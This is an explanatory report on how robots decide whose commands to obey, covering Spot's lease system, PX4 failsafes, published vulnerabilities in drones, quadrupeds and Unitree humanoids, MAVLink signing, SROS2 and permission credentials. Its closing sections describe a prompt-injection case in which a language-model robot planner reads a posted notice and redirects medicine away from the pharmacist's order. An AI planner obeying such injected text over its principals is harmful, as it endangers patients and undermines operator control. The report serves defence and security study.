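Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, gives control to one owner at a time. The owner holds a lease, a numbered token that must accompany every command that moves the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, a program requests the lease and receives it if nobody else holds it, then sends regular signals to keep it. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another program may acquire it. The first owner can still recover the lease by signalling again before another program takes it. A program returns the lease when it finishes, so that the next one doesn't have to wait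 for it to go stale.

Suppose the hospital used a Spot and the pharmacy's dispatch program held lease [7]. To send the robot to Station 101, the program delegates control to the navigation service by creating a sub-lease, [7, 1]. The navigation service then creates its own sub-lease, [7, 1, 1], for the service that executes movement commands. Then a nurse takes control with a tablet and gets lease [8]. The robot compares leases number by number from the left, and the lease with the higher number at the first difference counts as newer. Because 8 is higher than 7, the robot now rejects every command that carries a lease starting with 7.

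Owners can also split control of the body, so that one program moves the legs while another works the gripper.

The lease numbers also stop some replay attacks as a side effect. If someone recorded a command sent under lease [7] and sent it again after the nurse had taken over, the robot would reject it as old. Each lease also includes an epoch, and the robot compares numbers only within the same epoch. In an interface file for programmers, Boston Dynamics (2022) suggests that the lease service could generate a random epoch each time it starts. A lease recorded before a crash would then be invalid after the restart, even if the robot had lost its record of the old numbers.

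A program can also take the lease by force while another program is using it. Boston Dynamics reserves this for a human who is aware of what they are taking control from. This is sensible because taking control from a colleague's program while the robot is on a staircase could cause a fall. But the request for a forced takeover has no field for confirming that the person knows whom they are displacing. According to the interface file, such requests succeed in most cases, although future policies may block some.

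Programmers routinely write software that takes control by force. *Sending Commands to Boston Dynamics Spot* (2021), a university tutorial from UW Robot Learning, includes a script that logs in to the robot, clears the emergency stop and takes the lease by force. DroneDeploy, whose software can control Spot, documents a function called "acquire" that takes the lease by force if another client owns it. If two such programs ran at once and each retried after losing the lease, they could keep taking the robot from each other, and a nurse with the tablet would have no higher priority than either program.

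The lease is a stronger check than a channel name, because a command needs a token that the robot's own lease service issued. However, the token shows only that its holder, or a program that delegated to it, was the latest to obtain control, not that the hospital wanted that program in charge. Boston Dynamics presents ownership as protection against accidental commands, and relies on Spot's login and certificates to establish identity. The robot records the owner's program name and user name, so the hospital could find out afterwards whose account took control of the robot.

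Control of Spot passes to whoever took its lease last, and it can change hands at any moment while the robot is running. This leaves no list of ranks for an attacker to edit, but it also means the hospital can't use lease numbers to rank a pharmacist above a contractor's script.

### Pilots, autopilots and failsafes

A drone autopilot has to choose between commands from the pilot's sticks, a stored mission and its own emergency responses. The flight mode determines whether the sticks or the mission steers the aircraft. A failsafe, which is an automatic response to a problem such as a lost radio link or a low battery, can interrupt either.

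*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, ranks the possible failsafe responses in increasing order of severity: a warning, holding position, returning home, landing, stopping the motors and "flight termination", which turns off all the controllers and can release a parachute. If several failsafes trigger together, the drone takes the most severe action. For example, if losing the pilot's radio triggers a return and losing the ground station triggers a landing, a drone that loses both will land.

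The pilot can usually override a failsafe. By default, most failsafes first make the drone hold its position for a set time, during which the pilot can take over by switching modes. Moving the sticks is not enough, so a knock to the transmitter won't cancel the emergency response. A more severe failsafe can still override a pilot who has taken over. A version under development allows two geofences (virtual boundaries), one inside the other. If the drone crosses the inner boundary and the pilot takes over, crossing the outer one still triggers the more severe action.

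In this ranking, "pilot" also refers to an input channel. PX4 accepts manual control from a radio transmitter or from a joystick connected over a data link, and ArduPilot's *Pilot Control Failsafe* describes the same two routes for underwater vehicles. The ground station can also switch modes, which is enough to override most failsafes. Anyone who can send the right messages over an unauthenticated link therefore gets the pilot's priority.

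The person who configures the drone sets much of this ranking through stored parameters. One parameter lists the flight modes in which the drone ignores the loss of manual control. Others set the response to a lost link or a crossed boundary, and the choices include "disabled" or "none". Some edits take effect in flight. In the development version of PX4, changing a setting when the drone is already outside the inner boundary triggers the response at once.

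Changing the priority numbers would not keep out an attacker who can use a trusted channel. If the hospital raised the joystick's priority from 100 to 255, a forged joystick command would also have priority 255. The number ranks a channel but doesn't prove who is sending on it, so the robot has to verify the sender before the arbiter compares priorities.

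## Weaknesses in command links and robot software

Several robots and drones in use in 2026 obeyed commands without checking who had sent them. On some, an outsider could give orders that the machine treated as the operator's. On others, an outsider could take over the computer that controls movement and change or switch off any priorities it applied. Almost all the evidence comes from researchers' tests, so it shows what attackers could do but little about how often they try.

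### Drones that accept any message

MAVLink is a message format that drones and ground stations use to exchange commands and flight data. By default, it doesn't require senders to prove who they are. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published this as a flaw in the drone autopilot PX4. According to the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), anyone who can reach the MAVLink interface can send any message unless the owner has turned on message signing.

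One such message is the mode change that overrides most of PX4's failsafes, so an outsider who sends it has the same priority as the pilot. Another MAVLink message opens a command shell, a text interface for running commands on the autopilot. Someone with access to the shell could probably change the stored responses to a lost link or a crossed boundary, and so change the robot's priorities as well as exploit them.

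CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) rates the flaw as critical, scoring it 9.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 9.3 on version 4.0. Both scores are based on an attack over a network that needs no account and no help from the user. They don't measure how many drones have a link that strangers can reach.

PX4's developers recommend enabling message signing on every link except USB. The sender then adds a code computed with a secret key to each message, and the autopilot rejects unsigned messages. A drone with an exposed link stays vulnerable until somebody turns signing on. CISA also advises owners to keep control systems off the internet and behind firewalls. When it published the advisory on 31 March, it had received no reports of public exploitation of the flaw.

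### An operator who can't get control back

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, published in July 2026 by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, disclosed three flaws in the robot.

One weakness is a missing login. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) reports that anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network can open its administration page, watch its cameras, drive it, manage its sensors and issue stop and emergency-stop commands. This gives an outsider the same access as the operator. A related flaw lets someone with a modified copy of the control app join a live session without the real operator noticing, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

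The remaining flaw lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator, send the robot other commands and prevent the operator from regaining control. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) attributes the flaw to a lack of cryptographic protection for the messages between operator and robot.

A priority ranking can't prevent an attacker from blocking commands, because an arbiter ranks only the commands that reach it. If someone blocks the nurse's joystick messages to the hospital robot, the joystick input soon times out and the arbiter gives control of the wheels to the next-ranked input, just as if she had let go. Authentication would stop the attacker from sending commands in her name, but it wouldn't get her own commands through. The robot also needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with the person steering it.

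INCIBE's notice lists no solution for any of the three flaws. It rates both the missing login and the lockout 8.7 on CVSS 4.0. The only difference from the MAVLink rating is that the attacker must be on a nearby network. The modified app scores 7.7 because the attack is harder. None of the four ratings records effects beyond the system under attack, so a flaw in a robot that could knock someone over scores no higher than the same flaw in an office computer.

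### The Unitree G1 and its cloud service

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Each flaw let him gain root access (unrestricted administrator rights) on the computer that controls the robot's movement.

An attacker on the robot's local network can exploit CVE-2026-76639. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the robot accepted messages into its internal command system without a login. It also did not restrict where uploaded files were saved, so an attacker could place a file among the programs the robot runs as root.

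To exploit CVE-2026-76640, an attacker starts within Bluetooth range of the robot. The robot gave any nearby device its secret key on request, but the key was encrypted and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the service required a valid Unitree account but didn't check whether that account owned the robot. An account holder could therefore obtain the key to somebody else's G1 EDU, use it to pass Bluetooth authentication, and reach the Wi-Fi setup software, where a memory error led to root access.

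The cloud service authenticated the account but did not check what it was authorised to do. The hospital robot had the same flaw, which let a cleaner's tablet redirect medicine. An attacker would have to borrow that tablet from someone in the building, whereas anybody could open a Unitree account. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's finding that the same key also unlocked the signalling for remote connections, so the missing check exposed both channels.

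Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian computer-security magazine Xakep. A fault in a single unit is therefore an unlikely explanation. He also showed that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range, but he tested this on only two robots in the same room. It is unknown how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse with dozens of robots, or whether other Unitree models have the same two flaws.

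### What root access does to the ranking

The computer that Laflamme took over controls the camera, speaker and motors of the G1, a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). He says an attacker could use the computer to tamper with the robot's perception and movement and to disable collision detection and other safety checks.

If the hospital robot had a similar design, an attacker with root access could control it without outranking anyone. The attacker could raise the priority of a false input, stop the arbiter or send speeds straight to the motor controller. The attacker could also edit a speed limit stored in a file. The robot could keep reporting a normal trip to Station 101 while it drove somewhere else, because the attacker would also control the software that writes the reports.

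Signed commands wouldn't help if the program that verifies the signatures ran on a computer the attacker controlled, since the attacker could replace the program. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the attacker can't do this, so their signed missions have the same limit.

Protections outside the compromised computer would still work, such as a red button wired to cut motor power, or a speed limit in a separate controller that doesn't accept new limits from the main computer. If the hospital wants its top two ranks to hold against an attacker with root access, it has to enforce them outside the machine that plans deliveries.

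Flaws in Unitree's other products show further ways to bypass an arbiter. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) covers the Go2, a four-legged robot whose internal command channel had no authentication or authorisation. An outsider on the network could attach a program to a button on the operator's controller. The program ran with root rights when the operator next pressed that button, and the attachment survived a restart. Checking who pressed the button would not have exposed the attack, because the operator really had pressed it.

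Software updates are another route. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes how Unitree encrypted its updates with key material that outsiders could obtain. They could then alter an update and encrypt it again, and the robot would accept it. The weakness appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026, although nobody had by then publicly documented a way to deliver an altered update. The usual remedy is a digital signature, which the robot can verify but only the manufacturer can create.

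### Which fixes have reached the G1

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026. According to Xakep, an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Keys that the service gave to the wrong people before the fix may therefore still work. The change also broke Laflamme's demonstration of an attack spreading between robots, which depended on getting the second robot's key from the cloud.

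It is less clear whether the robot's own software has been fixed. On 28 August The Hacker News found no Unitree guidance naming a corrected version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), last modified the same day, covers versions up to 1.5.2 and lists no fixed release. Xakep reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but hadn't said whether public releases included them.

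In the most recent account, published by Modern Robotics & A.I. in December, Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The release reportedly blocks the attack, but he hasn't checked this himself. A fix therefore probably exists, but it hasn't been independently confirmed. Owners with version 1.5.2 or earlier should assume that their robots are vulnerable, particularly to the local-network attack, which doesn't need a key from the cloud.

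Unitree's handling of an earlier flaw is a reason for caution. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* described a Bluetooth weakness, made public in September 2025, that gave attackers root access to four Unitree models and could spread from robot to robot. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*. About a year later, Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch and that the authentication design behind the flaw remained in robots on sale.

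### Industrial arms

Researchers were examining robot controllers well before humanoids went on sale. In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues published *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, which reported an experiment rather than an investigation of an attack on a factory. A controller is the computer that turns a program into movements of the arm's joints, so whoever commands it doesn't have to compete with higher-level software.

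Industrial arms have traditionally worked in fenced cells. An attacker can't alter a fence over a network, so it keeps people out of the arm's reach even when the controller accepts commands from the wrong person. It doesn't protect the product on the workbench. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) puts the impact force of a typical industrial arm above 10,000 newtons, compared with more than 3,000 for a four-legged robot.

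Robots have since moved out from behind the fences into spaces they share with people. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require that malicious interference with a machine's control system doesn't create a dangerous situation, according to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, a Japanese news summary. This makes command security part of machine safety, so manufacturers will have to consider what happens when somebody sends a robot arm the wrong commands, as well as showing that it is safe when it receives the right ones.

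### How common these weaknesses are

Sabouri's survey is the broadest review of remotely operated four-legged robots. Sabouri screened 847 records from a database search, added sources from elsewhere, and kept 130 publications. Only 15 offered peer-reviewed evidence from tests on four-legged robots. Most of the others covered related machines, such as drones and self-driving cars, or were manufacturers' documents and security notices. Sabouri calls research on the security of four-legged robots "nascent", and there is too little evidence to show how common a given weakness is among them.

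The survey identifies a design difference that affects how far an attack can spread. Boston Dynamics' Spot uses separate cryptographic keys for each robot, while Unitree robots have had credentials that worked across a whole fleet. Someone who extracts a shared credential from one robot can use it on all the others. Separate keys limit the damage to one robot, but the G1's cloud service shows that this limit depends on whoever issues the keys.

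Sabouri also notes that authentication at one layer of a robot's communications doesn't automatically extend to the next. A hospital might protect its Wi-Fi with a strong password and still run robots that obey any device on the network. The Vision 60 has this weakness because it lacks a login, so an attacker needs only access to its internal Wi-Fi.

The technology for better protection already exists. Sabouri rates defences on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, with nine the most mature. Protections for communication links score 7 to 9, so robots in the field already use them. Defences for a robot's perception and for its human operator are mostly experimental and score 3 to 5. Logins, message signing and ownership checks are well understood, so the failures in the MAVLink, Vision 60 and G1 cases came from leaving them out or switched off.

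A database launched in December 2026 gives broader figures. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, built it with help from the security company VicOne. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it contains 255 published flaws specific to robots:

| Finding | Flaws | Share of the 255 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
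| Evidence confirms that a fix exists | 127 | 49.8% |
| The group judges that the flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

In the same database, 90% of the flaws in AI software have a confirmed fix. These percentages cover only published flaws, so they don't mean that 65.5% of robots are open to attack. Researchers tend to study machines they can afford and flaws they can demonstrate. VicOne also sells security products for robots, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Still, the gap between robots and AI software suggests that robot owners often wait longer for a fix or never get one.

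### Access to robots outside the laboratory

Home robots show that a missing check can expose machines in everyday use. In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a games controller. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that he found he could also control about 6,700 other vacuums around the world and see their camera feeds and floor plans. DJI's servers hadn't properly checked which machines he was entitled to control. He reported the problem and DJI released updates, although some security concerns remained at the time.

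Shark's vacuums had a similar weakness. Each carried a digital certificate that identified it to the company's cloud service, but the certificate's permissions were so broad that one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region. The researcher who found this tested it on two vacuums he had bought. He also watched one region's traffic for a day and saw about 674,000 machines send a type of reply linked to the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that this doesn't mean anyone hacked those machines. Shark fixed the permissions in its cloud service by 20 July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

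Both cases resemble the fleet design in which one dispatcher instructs every robot. A faulty permission check at the centre can expose thousands of machines, but the company can repair it for all of them at once. Flaws in the robots themselves usually require an update on each machine, and a hospital may hesitate to install one on a robot that is delivering medicine.

None of these cases involved a known criminal attack. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) records that the G1's Bluetooth flaw was not in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. But a robot that doesn't authenticate its commands can't record who really sent them. If a forged order sent P1 to Station 103, the hospital's log might show an ordinary instruction from the pharmacy, and the staff would probably assume the order was a mistake.

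## Authenticated command channels

Since version 2, MAVLink has offered message signing to authenticate commands. According to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), operators often leave it off, which exposes PX4 drones to the flaw CVE-2026-1579.

A developer posting as lm (2013), in *RFC*, proposed adding authentication to MAVLink before adding encryption. They argued that authentication provides most of the safety benefit, because a drone would accept commands only from its own ground station and nobody could replay old ones.

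### How MAVLink signs a message

The operator's computer and the robot hold the same secret key, which is 32 bytes long. The sender adds 13 bytes to each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* divides them into three fields:

| Field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Link number | 1 byte | Identifies the communication link, such as Wi-Fi or a radio |
| Timestamp | 6 bytes (48 bits) | Counts units of 10 microseconds since 1 January 2015 |
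| Tag | 6 bytes (48 bits) | Shows that the sender had the key and that the message is intact |

The sender computes the tag as

tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + CRC + link number + timestamp),

where + means joining the pieces end to end. The header includes the numbers of the sending system and component, the payload contains the command, and the CRC is a checksum that catches transmission errors. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, and changing any part of the input changes the output unpredictably. An outsider can run the function but doesn't know the key, so can't compute the right tag. The robot knows the key, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

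*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes MAVLink's tag as an HMAC, a standard construction that hashes the key and message in two passes, but MAVLink's formula uses only one. Someone who sees the full output of a one-pass tag can compute a valid output for a longer message. MAVLink blocks this attack by sending only 48 of the 256 bits.

The robot rejects a signed message if any of these is true:

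- The timestamp is older than that of the previous message from the same system, component and link number.
- The tag doesn't match the one the robot computes.
- The timestamp is more than a minute behind the robot's own.

Suppose the hospital robot uses MAVLink, and at 14:00 on Tuesday the pharmacy's computer orders it to take P1 to Station 101. The computer sent its previous message one second earlier. The table compares that order with a version an attacker changes on the way, and with a recording of Monday's genuine order to go to Station 103.

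| Check | Genuine order | Order changed to Station 103 | Monday's order, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it newer than the last message? | Yes, by a second | Yes, by a second | No, it is a day older |
| Does the tag match? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it less than a minute behind the robot's clock? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

An attacker can't reuse an old command by giving it a new timestamp, because the tag is computed partly from the timestamp and would no longer match. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that the link number stops an attacker from recording a command on one link and replaying it on another. For this to work, the robot needs a single record of timestamps covering all its links.

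The timestamp rule sometimes rejects genuine commands too. If two ground stations choose the same link number, the robot treats their messages as one stream and rejects many from the station whose timestamps are behind. The rule can also reject packets that a network delivers out of order. *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, considers a proposal to accept packets up to ten seconds late. One contributor thought it safer to keep the strict rule on Wi-Fi and radio links, where outsiders can record messages.

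### The odds of guessing a tag

A 48-bit tag has 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion. An attacker who tries different tags on the same message will try about half of them on average before finding the right one. At 1,000 guesses a second, that takes about 4,500 years. If every guess is independent, for example because each is for a new message, the average doubles to about 8,900 years. A full day of guessing has roughly a 1 in 3.3 million chance of success.

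Many drone radios are too slow to carry that many guesses. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives their data rates as 19,200 to 250,000 bits a second. The slowest of these links would carry fewer than 190 messages a second, even if each message contained only the 13 signature bytes.

With a 40-bit tag, the 4,500 years would shrink to about 17. The satellite navigation system Galileo uses tags of this length in its authentication protocol, according to *TBRD* (2025).

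These figures also hold only if the key is hard to guess. MAVLink lets an operator make the key by running a typed phrase through SHA-256. If the phrase is common, an attacker who has recorded a signed message can test likely phrases on their own computer, much faster than 1,000 a second and without sending the robot anything. A randomly generated key avoids this. MAVLink's documentation also recommends removing signatures from log files so attackers can't collect them there.

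### Key storage and unsigned messages

An attacker could get a copy of the key or send a type of message that the robot accepts unsigned. Both are far more practical than guessing tags for 4,500 years.

PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes three settings for signing: off (the default), required on every link except USB, and required on every link including USB. Whichever setting the owner chooses, PX4 accepts all messages until somebody installs a key, so a hospital could choose the strictest setting and still have a robot that obeys anyone.

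PX4 accepts a new key only over USB and silently ignores attempts to set one over radio or a network, so a remote attacker can't replace the key. It stores the key in a file on the SD card, which anyone who removes the card can read. Removing the card also turns signing off. An attacker who copies the key and puts the card back is harder to notice, because the robot keeps working normally while the attacker sends signed commands over Wi-Fi. If the hospital robot stored its key this way, its authentication would depend partly on the lock on its casing.

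PX4 always accepts three types of message unsigned: radio status reports, positions of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. It does so because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. None of these is an operator's command, but a drone that avoids reported traffic might change course because of a false report.

Developers of other MAVLink software can choose their own exceptions. One option in MAVLink's documentation is to accept every unsigned message until the first signed one arrives. This makes setup easier, but an outsider could give the robot orders before then. Another option is to accept incorrectly signed messages, which might help an owner find a lost drone with a corrupted key. MAVLink's developers want software that does this to display a conspicuous warning.

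Restarting a robot can also make it accept old messages. MAVLink's developers recommend saving the timestamp at least once a minute, so that a restarted robot can still tell which messages are old. PX4 saves it only when somebody installs a key and when the drone shuts down properly. But most owners turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved timestamp usually dates from when the key was installed. If the drone also starts without a reliable clock, it might accept any message recorded since then, until a new signed message or a satellite fix corrects its time, and a robot inside a hospital can't count on a satellite fix.

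### Shared keys, certificates and login tokens

A shared key proves that a message came from someone who has the key. If the pharmacy's computer, a ward tablet and a contractor's laptop all have it, any of them can sign a message in another's name. If someone steals the tablet, the hospital has to change the key on the robot and every other device that has it. MAVLink permits a separate key for each device, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link.

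Public-key signatures avoid this problem by using two matching keys. The sender signs with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a public key that can't create new signatures. An attacker who takes the robot apart therefore can't use its copy of the pharmacist's public key to forge her orders. An authority the robot trusts signs a certificate linking each public key to a named device. The hospital can cancel the stolen tablet's certificate without cancelling the others.

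According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), which covers version 4.0 of Spot's software, the robot presents a certificate so that a tablet can confirm the robot is genuine. The two then encrypt their connection with TLS, the protocol that protects websites. The user logs in with a password, and Spot issues a signed token that accompanies later requests. Each robot accepts only tokens it signed with its own key.

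Spot requires passwords of at least 12 characters and allows six login attempts a minute for each account. Sabouri says Spot also checks a certificate on the user's device. Boston Dynamics doesn't mention such a check for its command interface, so someone with a stolen password might be able to log in from any device that can reach the robot.

Spot has two roles, administrators who configure the robot and users who operate it. Anyone with the user role can send the robot to Station 103. The drone maker Fotokite narrows access slightly. Its *Authentication and security* describes tokens that carry a "read" permission, a "control" permission or both, and that expire after 24 hours. A ward screen that only shows a robot's location would need just the "read" permission, so a thief who stole its token couldn't use it to drive anything.

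Protection also has to extend all the way from the operator to the robot. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers changed a drone command at a compromised 5G base station, after the station had removed the radio encryption. The drone carried out the altered command while the operator's session looked normal. A tag computed on the operator's computer and checked on the drone would expose the change, because the base station doesn't have the key needed to compute a matching tag. A hospital's Wi-Fi password likewise protects a message only as far as the access point.

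### Deciding who can publish on each channel

These checks protect commands that come from outside the robot. Inside the robot, ROS 2's security tools (SROS2) can restrict the joystick's channel to the joystick's own program, a restriction twist_mux doesn't enforce.

SROS2 gives each program, or group of programs, an enclave, which is a set of security files that includes a certificate, a private key and a signed list of the channels the program may publish on or read. In an example from ROS 2's *Setting access controls*, a program may publish on a channel called "chatter" and a few others it needs to run, and the policy denies everything else. When a user tries to redirect its output to another channel, the program fails to start. With a similar policy on the hospital robot, a compromised camera program couldn't claim the joystick's priority of 100 or cancel a nurse's pause.

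Engineers have to turn this protection on. ROS 2's documentation warns that security is off by default, even when the right files are in place. Once it is on, a program with missing or faulty files will still start, but without security. *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) explains that secured programs won't communicate with unsecured ones. A nurse might therefore use a joystick whose program appears to be running and find that the robot doesn't respond. A stricter setting, "Enforce", stops such a program from starting, so engineers are more likely to find the fault before the nurse does.

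According to ROS 2's design documents, an enclave can cover a single process, a user, a whole robot or a swarm. If one covers the whole robot, the camera program has the joystick's permissions too. Permissions can also last too long. Those in the tutorial run from June 2021 to May 2031, and a hospital that copied these dates would give a thief years to use a stolen key. The key that signs the permission lists needs the most protection and shouldn't be stored on the robot, because whoever has it can grant any program access to any channel.

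Sabouri attributes the patchy use of SROS2 to the work of maintaining it rather than to weak cryptography. Somebody has to issue certificates, write permissions, and replace or revoke keys, and small organisations tend to put this off indefinitely. Sabouri considers turning on and properly configuring the existing authentication the most effective single improvement for anyone running four-legged robots.

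SROS2 controls which channels a program can use but not what it sends on them. The navigation program needs permission to publish driving commands, and that permission covers a drive to Station 103 as well as one to Station 101.

### Credentials that carry permissions

*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a system for uncrewed army vehicles that gives each operator's device a list of permitted operations. The system separates a device's identity from its authority. An offline certificate authority certifies the device's identity. The commander then signs a credential that names the sender, the receiver, the operations the sender may order, and the start and end times.

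When a vehicle receives a credential, it checks the commander's signature, the dates, both devices' public keys and a signed list of cancelled credentials. It then checks every message for a valid 16-byte tag and a timestamp within a 400-millisecond window, and discards duplicates. Finally, it checks that the credential allows that type of message. In the hospital, the cleaner's tablet could have a credential that only lets it ask robots to move aside. If someone borrowed the tablet to redirect P1, the command would pass the identity check but fail the permission check.

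The commander can hand a vehicle over from one control station to another in two ways. One is to cancel the first station's credential and connect the second. The other works when both stations are already connected: the commander issues new credentials that give control to the second station and reduce the first to monitoring. Rebolo and colleagues timed each step seven times and calculated these ranges from the averages:

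| Handover method | All links on Wi-Fi | Army radio between commander and stations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one credential and connect the new station | 275–304 milliseconds | 1.20–1.82 seconds |
| Change both stations' permissions | 49–87 milliseconds | 0.97–1.84 seconds |

The low figures assume that the steps overlap completely, and the high figures assume that each step starts only after the previous one finishes. Neither includes the time the commander takes to press the buttons. Changing permissions is much faster on Wi-Fi, but the two new credentials travel separately, so the vehicle could briefly have two stations in control, or none, until both arrive.

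A robot can reject a cancelled credential only after it learns of the cancellation, so an attacker who captures a control station can block the radio to delay the list that cancels the station's credential. Expiry dates limit the damage, and shorter ones limit it more, but a robot that stays out of contact for too long may then stop accepting its rightful operator.

The evidence for this design is still limited. The prototype ran on four portable computers, one of which stood in for the vehicle. Rebolo and colleagues argued only informally that the design would resist attacks. They describe MAVLink as lacking authentication, overlooking the optional signing in version 2, so they don't compare their system with that signing.

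The design works with existing drone software because separate programs at each end wrap and unwrap ordinary MAVLink messages. A device connected between the unwrapping program and the autopilot could therefore send commands that bypass the permission check. Anyone who stole the commander's signing key could also issue a credential for any operation.

Like SROS2, the permission check covers only the type of message, so a pharmacist who is allowed to set destinations can choose either Station 101 or Station 103. Limiting a delivery to one station requires a more detailed permission, such as a signed mission.

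### The delay that security adds

Sabouri estimates that encrypting messages delays each packet by 1 to 3 milliseconds on a typical robot's computer. A robot moving at one metre a second covers at most 3 millimetres in that time. If its path follower issues a command every 50 milliseconds, the delay is unlikely to matter. Rebolo and colleagues measured similar processing times in their all-Wi-Fi tests, between 1.0 and 2.7 milliseconds a message.

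Setting up a new encrypted connection takes longer, about 100 to 150 milliseconds by Sabouri's estimate. That is harmless when the robot is on its charger, but on a staircase a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step. A robot that loses its connection there can't safely wait for a full setup. If both sides keep the details of the earlier session, they can reconnect in under 10 milliseconds.

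### Attacks that authentication doesn't stop

An attacker with a stolen key can sign an order that passes every check. Software that looks for unusual traffic may help catch such orders. Sabouri reports that one detector for ROS 2 had an accuracy of 97.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, or about 18 of every 1,000 harmless samples. That is enough for staff to start ignoring its alerts. Its developers tested it on general ROS 2 traffic, and no dataset yet exists for four-legged robots.

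An attacker who infects the pharmacy's computer can use the key without stealing it. The computer could show the pharmacist Station 101 while signing an order for Station 103. A tamper-resistant chip would stop the attacker from copying the key, but not from using it through the infected computer. Permissions limit what the attacker can order, and the hospital can cancel the computer's credential once somebody notices the attack.

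A pharmacist can also send a harmful order herself. She may be dishonest, or a fake phone call may have convinced her that Station 101 is closing. In both cases, the robot receives a genuine order from someone entitled to give it. The hospital could require a second person to approve redirected medicine, although this would slow urgent changes.

Stricter checks on a message's format don't stop harmful commands that follow the protocol's rules. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) discusses SMACCMPilot, an autopilot that US defence researchers developed to show how far careful software engineering could protect a drone. The autopilot authenticated every command and rejected any that broke the protocol's rules, but it remained vulnerable to harmful commands that followed them.

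Authentication can't get a jammed command through either. A radio that keeps changing frequency is harder to jam, and a second link gives commands another route. Sabouri puts typical switching times between links at about two seconds, but a four-legged robot on difficult ground needs to switch in less than 0.2 seconds. The survey found no tests of either defence on such robots. Researchers have shown that a suitable controller can keep a real four-legged robot stable when commands arrive up to half a second late, but they have not shown this under deliberate attack.

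Finally, an authenticated channel can carry orders from a planner that an attacker has manipulated. Suppose the hospital robot's camera captures the notice about Station 103 and the robot's language-model planner changes the destination. The planner sends the new route through its secured channel, with a valid key and permission to publish there. Every check succeeds because the order did come from the planner. Whether the planner issues that order depends on how its language model ranks the notice against the pharmacist's instruction.

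## How language-model planners rank instructions

If the hospital robot's planner is a language model, its input contains the hospital's rules, the pharmacist's order for Station 101 and any text the camera has just read, including the notice about Station 103. An instruction hierarchy is the ranking of these sources that developers train a model to follow. A planner that reliably followed its hierarchy would treat the notice as information and keep Station 101 as the destination. But the hierarchy is a learned tendency, and some models follow it far more reliably than others.

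### Role markers

The program that runs a chat model joins all the messages into one sequence and adds special markers to show the role of each. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of ranking these roles. It distinguishes four types of message: system messages, written by the application's developer; user messages; the model's own earlier outputs; and tool outputs, such as search results. For the hospital robot, the system message could hold the hospital's rules and the user message could hold the pharmacist's order. Text from the camera would count as a tool output and rank lowest.

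Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compare a model that doesn't rank its instructions to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. In such a model, a sentence on a web page can have as much influence as the developer's rules.

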